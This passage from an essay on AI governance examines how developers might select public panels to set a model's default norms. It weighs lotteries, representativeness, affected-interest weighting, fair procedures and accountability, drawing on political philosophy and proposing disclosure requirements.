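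In a developer's consultation, one organization can write the question, choose the screen, decide who passes and interpret the results. For the 2023 exercise, Anthropic shared this work with the Collective Intelligence Project, but nobody represented the people who failed the screen. Huang and colleagues suggest that their method could be fair because "every participant has an equal ability to express their views and vote," but this equality applies only to the people who were admitted. A developer could have an honest reason for a screen and still benefit if it happened to remove critics. Without an opposing party, nobody would have the job of pointing this out.

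The developer does have reasons to screen participants. Without a screen, the pilots for the 2023 exercise produced poor data, despite attempts to educate participants. Confused or careless answers also burden the other participants, because people have to vote on each other's statements. A developer also needs rules it can use to train a model, and it may have a small budget and little time for a first experiment.

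These reasons justify some control over who takes part, but only through fairly narrow measures, such as checking answers when the data is poor and teaching participants who are confused. At the $12 to $15 an hour that the Collective Dialogues team paid, 20 minutes of teaching would add $4 to $5 per person, or $4,000 to $5,000 for 1,000 people. That would be a large increase for a team spending about $10,000 on each subject, but a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

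A developer could test whether it needs a familiarity screen by randomly assigning pilot participants to three groups. The first would face the screen, the second an attention check, and the third an attention check followed by 20 minutes of teaching. Reviewers who did not know which group wrote each statement could then count the unusable ones. If the third group did about as well as the first, the developer could no longer cite poor data as a reason to exclude people who don't follow AI. If the third group did much worse, the developer would have evidence for its screen that outsiders could examine.

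## Which selection rules could make a panel's norms legitimate

Nearly everyone will be off the panel, however well a developer recruits. In this section, a panel's norms are legitimate if people who were not on it have a good reason to accept them as the model's defaults, meaning what the model does when nobody has asked for something else. Whether people do accept them is a separate question, discussed earlier. Philosophers have proposed at least five reasons to accept a panel's norms, and each supports a different way of choosing the panel.

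One hypothetical case can test all five. A developer recruits 1,000 adults from several countries through an online survey company and asks how its model should respond when a user wants to know which side is right in a political dispute. Participants must read English, and each answers alone. Of the 1,000, 620 want the model to set out the main positions without choosing one, and 380 want it to say which position has the better arguments. The developer makes the majority's preference its default worldwide. A farmer in Tanzania, who uses the model in Swahili, would have liked it to say which party's fertilizer policy is more likely to work. Does she have a good reason to accept the default?

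### An equal chance of serving

Nobody has a better claim than anyone else to write a model's rules, but a panel can't include everyone. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, describe a lottery as a fair way to distribute something scarce among people with equal claims to it. A lottery also disregards people's qualities and connections, so a company that uses one can't favor its admirers. Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, argues that an equal chance of selection is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote.

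The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elections with lotteries. He told Rutgers, in *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, that elections waste much of what ordinary people know and care about. His book *Lottocracy* proposes 20 legislatures, each covering a single subject and made up of 450 randomly selected members. In a review also titled *Lottocracy*, Greene (2026) reports that Guerrero puts a person's lifetime odds of serving at roughly 12% and considers this more meaningful than the tiny chance of changing an election result.

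An AI panel could not offer odds like these. If a model had 500 million users and its developer drew a new panel of 1,000 every year for 60 years, each user would have about a 0.012% chance of ever serving, which is a thousandth of Guerrero's figure. The farmer could still value having an equal chance, though the chance would be too small to value for its size.

This account supports a lottery that gives every member of the target population the same chance of serving, the $k/n$ ideal described earlier. An equal chance of being invited is not enough. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, another review of Guerrero's book, notes that someone living off a trust fund can accept a seat more easily than someone caring for a sick grandparent. A developer would need to offer translation, pay and practical help, and even then some people would refuse.

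The same review contains a harder objection. If a country picked its rulers by lottery at age 18 and let them rule for life, everyone would have an equal chance of ruling, but almost everyone would then have no control over the government. Although a fair lottery can explain why the farmer has no complaint about not getting a seat, it doesn't explain why she should accept the winners' decisions.

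Delannoi and colleagues are cautious about using lotteries to choose lawmakers. They note that most people today understand political equality as an equal right to choose officials and to seek office, not an equal right to hold it. They think random selection works best for choosing impartial guardians of the political process, such as a body that enforces ethics rules for legislators. For an AI developer, that would mean using a lottery to choose the people who check how it handles public input, but not necessarily those who write the rules for AI behavior.

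### Resembling the public

The farmer might instead accept the panel's rule because it shows what the public would think if it were better informed. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll to find this out. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced information, hold moderated discussions, and then survey them again. If the first answers match the public's, the second answers should show what the public would conclude under the same conditions. Fishkin writes that this gives the method "a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people" (quoted in Lafont (2017), *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*).

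The best selection rule on this account is to draw a large random sample, with quotas on the traits and attitudes that affect people's answers. Delannoi and colleagues say that a panel should ideally have several hundred members, and that letting people volunteer or opt out changes the population the panel represents.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) that resemblance between representatives and the people they represent helps most when a group distrusts outsiders, or when its interests on a new issue are not yet clear. Someone who shares the group's experiences can then work out what it would want as the discussion develops. Many people have never thought about defaults for AI models, so a group's interests in them are often unclear. This is a reason to put members of such groups on the panel rather than just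 survey their existing opinions.

Resemblance is hard to achieve when most people refuse to take part. Mansbridge's *Introduction* opens a symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*. In the symposium, the political scientist Christopher Achen calls citizens' assemblies highly unrepresentative, saying that over 90% of the people invited in Canada and the Netherlands refused and that well-educated people had more than double their proportional share of seats in several assemblies. Landemore replies that quotas, pay and childcare reduce such distortions, and that elected parliaments are much less representative. Her comparison is a good defense of assemblies as an alternative to parliaments, but it is less helpful to an AI developer, whose panel would usually be an alternative to decisions by its own staff. Such a panel could still resemble the world's population poorly, even if it did so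 better than the staff.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that panel members stop mirroring the public's actual views as they learn, because they end up knowing more than the public and may disagree with it. Once they have changed their minds, the panel's likeness to the public no longer justifies giving it power. If the justification is instead that the panel has better judgment, a group of experts might deserve the power more.

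This is a strong objection to giving a panel the final say, but a weaker one to using its conclusions as evidence. Lafont accepts that a good Deliberative Poll reflects what most people would think if they were informed. She suggests that minorities could use such a poll to challenge a majority, by showing that a representative group came to share their view after hearing the arguments.

The hypothetical panel's votes don't show what an informed public would decide, because its members don't resemble the world's population and had no balanced information or discussion.

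### Seats for the people a decision affects

Another common view is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a demanding version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He pointed out that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made, and that the decision depends on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, he concluded, the process should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In principle, this would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything.

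A developer with a limited number of seats could give more of them to people with more at stake. Let $s_g$ be a group's share of the population and $w_g$ a weight for how strongly the decision affects its members. The group's share of the seats would then be

$$\frac{w_g s_g}{\sum_h w_h s_h}$$

For example, suppose people in countries with an election in the next few months make up 5% of the target population. If each of them is given three times the weight of anyone else, they get about 136 of the 1,000 seats instead of 50. The farmer might be one of them. People who don't use the model could also qualify, such as a local candidate whose policies it describes to voters.

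Choosing the weights is difficult because a developer that decides who has the most at stake can tilt the panel before anyone votes. It could count businesses that rely on the model as heavily affected and people offended by its answers as barely affected. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, authority or accountability a system's decision materially affects. This definition helps identify who should be heard, but not how many seats each group should get.

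In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) warns against using this principle to exclude people. She argues that human rights violations should concern everyone, including foreigners who will never live under the laws in question. If only the people most directly affected could decide, the most vulnerable among them might have nobody to protect them from the most powerful. Extra seats for affected groups are therefore easier to defend than a panel made up only of those groups.

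### Fair procedures when people disagree about morality

The philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from the fact that people hold different moral beliefs and will continue to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. A developer that simply chose the values it thought were right would impose them on everyone else.

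On this account, the farmer could accept a rule she disagrees with if the procedure gave her view the same consideration as other people's. The panel would need members from a wide range of religious, moral and political traditions, including small ones. Its decision procedure would matter at least as much as its membership.

Gabriel discussed several ways to find such principles, and they could lead to different defaults on political content:

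- **Look for agreement between moral traditions.** Both sides of the 620–380 vote would probably agree that the model should not invent quotations from politicians. They would not agree on whether it should choose a side.
- **Ask people to choose without knowing who they will be.** People who don't know which party they will support may want a neutral model. But if they might live under a government that censors the press, they may prefer one that gives frank answers.
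- **Combine people's actual preferences by voting.** A simple majority vote produces the neutral default. Under group-aware consensus, the same rule could fail if most of the 380 belonged to one opinion group.

People also disagree about which of these procedures is fair, and this is the account's hardest problem. Someone must choose a procedure before the panel can begin, and that choice may decide the result. A developer could reduce the problem by announcing the procedure in advance, explaining it, and checking whether other reasonable procedures would have produced the same default. Dissenters have more reason to accept a default that all of these procedures would produce than one that depends on the procedure the developer prefers.

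### Authorization and accountability

Lafont doubts that any sample can bind people who did not choose it. Her main concern is "blind deference", which means accepting someone's decisions with no reason to expect them to match your own values and goals. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows little about reproductive health does not if they follow the advice of an organization that shares their values.

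The farmer can't assume that the panel's majority shares her values. The panel split 620 to 380 on the same question, and she might have joined the 380. If she studies the arguments and finds that she agrees with the majority, she is relying on her own judgment rather than the panel's. Even a perfectly representative panel would not solve this problem, because it would be as divided as the public.

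The developer might reply that the user agreed to its terms and can stop using the model. But Lafont argues that free consent isn't enough for self-government, since people could freely authorize a dictator they could later dismiss. Lafont also worries that a panel's endorsement can make a policy look more popular than it is. In her example, a proposal wins 80% of a referendum vote instead of 65% because people with no view of their own followed the panel.

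Her account doesn't support any particular way of choosing members. It supports using panels to inform and provoke a wider debate, after which the public decides and can later change its mind. For an AI default, this could mean publishing the panel's arguments on both sides, inviting objections, letting users vote and reopening the question after a fixed period.

Landemore gives randomly selected assemblies a larger role. Replying to critics other than Lafont in Mansbridge's symposium, Landemore says she would prefer such assemblies to elected ones for making laws. But she also believes that the whole system needs occasional referendums to be legitimate, and that citizens should be able to trigger them by collecting signatures. So Landemore and Lafont agree that the wider public must have a say at some point, but disagree about whether a panel can decide for the public in the meantime.

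The most serious objection to Lafont's account is that its standard may be too strict. Everyone has to live with some decisions they oppose, and Goodin asked her whether her approach requires blind deference too. She answered that people who lose a court case about their rights at least receive reasons, which they can use to reopen the debate. Her theory also concerns laws, which governments can force people to obey. A default may need less authorization than a law, because the farmer can ask the model to drop its neutrality or try a competitor. This argument is weaker when users can't change the default, or when a school or government office has chosen the model for them.

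### Where the five accounts agree and disagree

The hypothetical panel is flawed under all five accounts. The table shows whether it would be enough for the developer to recruit a new panel by worldwide lottery and translate everything.

| Reason to accept the default | Problem with the 1,000 | Would a worldwide lottery with translation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had an equal chance | People who can't read English or aren't on the survey platform had no chance | Yes, if everyone could afford to serve and agreed to do so |
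| The panel shows what an informed public would think | Members don't resemble the public and had no time to learn | Only with balanced information, discussion and a correction for refusals |
| Affected people had seats | Seats did not depend on what people had at stake | Only if people's stakes were roughly equal |
| The procedure was fair to different moral views | Some traditions may have had no members, and a simple majority decided | Only with a decision rule that dissenters could also regard as fair |
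| The public authorized the rule and can challenge it | Nobody outside the panel could approve or reopen it | No |

The English requirement is the easiest fault to identify because it is a problem on each account of legitimacy. It gives some people no chance of serving, distorts the sample, leaves out people with a stake and removes moral traditions that are rare among English readers. If the developer also published the panel's reasoning only in English, many people would be unable to follow or challenge it.

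The accounts can also conflict. Extra seats for people facing an election make everyone's chances of being selected less equal. Giving small moral traditions enough members to be heard makes the panel resemble the population less closely. A developer can't satisfy every account in full, so it should say which one it relies on. For example, a developer that calls its panel representative is claiming that the panel resembles the population, which doesn't imply that anyone authorized the result.

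### Who the public is when a model crosses borders

Giving everyone an equal chance of selection, or making the panel closely resemble the population, means little until the developer specifies which population. There are at least three possible populations.

A developer could recruit the panel from its users, since they have to deal with the default directly and the developer can contact them. But if a default drives people away, the users who remain will tend to like it more than the original users did. A panel of users also excludes everyone who can't afford the model or has no access to it.

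Citizens of the developer's country can elect lawmakers who have power over the company, so they are the easiest public to connect to a real system of accountability. But a Tanzanian farmer has no vote in that country, and its citizens have no obvious right to decide how a model should discuss Tanzanian politics.

Including everyone the model affects would avoid both problems, but no list of these people exists. Lafont suggests that people affected by a rule and people subject to it have different kinds of claims. Justice requires us to regulate properly how we affect others, while democracy requires that people who must live under a rule can see themselves as its authors. For a chatbot, this distinction would give users and likely users a claim to help write its defaults, and everyone else a claim to protection from harm. A reasonable target population would then be all adults in the countries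 where the developer offers the model, whether or not they use it. People elsewhere could give evidence or challenge a default that harmed them.

The next choice is between one panel and many. A single global panel can set one rule for everyone, which suits subjects where differences between countries would be hard to justify. But if 1,000 seats followed population, Germany would get about ten and Kenya about seven, far too few to show what people in either country think. The average can also hide large differences. If 80% of people in one country and 30% in another of equal size want a neutral model, a panel covering both would adopt neutrality with 55% support.

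National panels would give each country the default most of its people prefer, so 75% of people overall would get what they want instead of 55%. They would also let members discuss the question in their own language and with some knowledge of local politics. But they would cost much more, and a national majority might choose a default that is unfair to a local minority. A government could pressure the panel or the company. It is also unclear which country's rule should apply when someone in Kenya asks about an election in Germany.

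The developer could also offer several defaults and let users choose. This works well for choosing between a neutral overview and a frank opinion, because one person's setting has little effect on anyone else, but it works badly when an answer could harm a third party. Bao and colleagues propose that safety, legal and privacy limits come first. Where legitimate groups still disagree, a system could present several positions, adapt to the context or refer the question to a participatory process.

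Current models may not be good at recognizing such cases. In a small pilot, Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses fully recognized and handled the difficulty. The researchers present the pilot as a demonstration rather than a measure of how often models fail in ordinary use.

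A combination of panels and user choice would probably work best for political content. A global panel could set a minimum standard, such as not inventing facts about candidates. National panels could decide how the model handles local disputes, and users could choose whether to hear the model's opinion. The farmer would then have to accept strangers' decisions only where a shared rule is necessary.

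### When a majority overrules dissenters

Even an ideal panel will usually be divided. Goodin, in his exchange with Lafont, cites a proof by Rae and Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way as often as possible. Suppose the members of a panel each support or oppose a proposal with equal probability, independently of each other. If the panel has an odd number of members and $T$ is the probability that all the others split evenly, a member gets their way with probability

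$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}T$$

If three panelists vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a change, the other two disagree half the time. Under majority rule, each member therefore gets their way 75% of the time. If change required unanimity, the figure would be 62.5%.

Someone who isn't on the panel gets their way only 50% of the time, which is the coin toss that worries Lafont. A member of a 1,001-person panel gets their way about 51.3% of the time, so under these assumptions, one person loses almost nothing by being left out. Excluding a group that shares an opinion is much more serious than excluding the same number of unrelated people. If 100 of the 1,001 members always voted together and the rest voted independently, the 100 would get their way more than 99.9% of the time. Without any seats, they would get it only 50% of the time.

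Real votes are rarely this random. A minority that disagrees with the majority on every issue will always lose, however fair each vote is. Lafont adds that people care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose. She argues that a majority vote alone cannot legitimately settle questions about fundamental rights.

A panel could therefore use a simple majority for matters such as the length of a political answer, which dissenters can live with or change. Rules that could expose a group to harassment, or deny its members information they need to vote, should require broad support across groups. The developer should also answer the minority's best argument in public. Lafont believes that people with power owe such an answer to those who must live with their decisions, even when convinced that those people are wrong.

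### Advice that the company can decline

AI developers usually treat a panel's conclusions as advice, as OpenAI did with its 2025 study. A company may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, since a panel can make mistakes or propose something illegal. But if the company can reject any recommendation, the panel hasn't authorized the model's defaults.

Citizens' assemblies have a similar problem. Briey and Minsart write in *The Tocqueville Review* that assemblies began as advisory bodies but now raise expectations well beyond that role. If people believe an assembly has expressed the will of the citizens, a political elite that ignores it can appear to be confiscating their power. In a survey they cite of 91 French-speaking Belgian members of parliament, 23% thought assemblies should have binding force.

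The evidence on how often governments follow assemblies' advice is mixed. In Mansbridge's symposium, Achen counts three Irish successes, on same-sex marriage, abortion and blasphemy. He says none of the 50 other Irish proposals had become law, nor had any from assemblies in Iceland and three Canadian provinces. Landemore cites an OECD study in which public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of cases. That figure covers only 55 cases with data, out of more than 600 the OECD has recorded, and authorities may accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

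A high adoption rate can also be misleading. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations, six of which the developer had already planned to follow. If the developer adopts only those six, it can report that it followed 60% of the public's advice, although the panel changed nothing. Achen makes a similar complaint about Ireland, where he thinks politicians used the assemblies as cover for changes most voters already supported. Landemore replies that the politicians had been unable to act without an assembly, so it still made a difference. A developer could publish its planned defaults before the panel meets to help outsiders judge whether the panel changed anything.

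Some of the five reasons weaken more than others when a panel's advice is non-binding. A panel that the company ignores can still show what an informed public would think. But an equal chance of giving advice is worth much less than an equal chance of deciding. Seats for affected people offer little protection if the company can overrule them whenever their interests conflict with its own. Lafont prefers advisory panels because she wants the public to make the final decision, so her argument doesn't justify leaving it to a company.

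A developer has several options between following every recommendation and being free to ignore them all. It could commit in advance to adopting any rule that passes a high threshold unless the rule breaks the law or a published safety limit. It could give written reasons for each refusal and let the panel respond. A second group, also chosen by lottery, could review the refusals, which is close to the guardian role Delannoi and colleagues recommend. The legal scholar Ethan Leib suggests in the symposium that assemblies could learn from juries, whose members take an oath and work under a judge's supervision. Any supervisor of an AI panel would need to be independent of the developer.

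### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders can't judge any of these claims from a list of members' ages and countries. The table lists what a developer would need to publish and, for each item, the reason for accepting the norms that depends on it most.

| Disclosure | Why outsiders need it | Reason that depends on it most |
|---|---|---|
| The target population, the sampling frame and who was missing from it | To see who had no chance of taking part | Equal chance |
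| How many people the developer invited, and response rates by group | To see who was less likely to accept | Equal chance; resemblance |
| The exact screening questions and how many people in each group failed them | To see whether the screen removed people with particular views | Resemblance |
| How the developer decided who was affected, and how many seats each group got | To see whether it favored some interests over others | Affected interests |
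| Every person or statement removed, by category and reason, with anonymized examples | To see whether moderators removed legitimate views | Fair procedure |
| Dropouts by group and stage | To see who was missing when the panel decided | Resemblance; affected interests |
| The decision rule, the votes by group and the minority's reasons | To see whether a majority overruled the same people repeatedly | Fair procedure |
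| The fate of each recommendation, with the developer's original plan, its reasons and a way to appeal | To see whether the panel had any influence and whether the public can challenge the result | Authorization and accountability |

Some of these figures will be hard to produce. For instance, a developer that recruits through an opt-in platform has no true response rate to publish. It should say so, and report how many people opened the study, passed each check and finished. If a group is so small that publishing its votes could identify someone, the developer could combine it with others or let an independent auditor examine the full data. The developer can easily report what happened to each recommendation, because it makes those decisions itself and can record its reasons as it goes.
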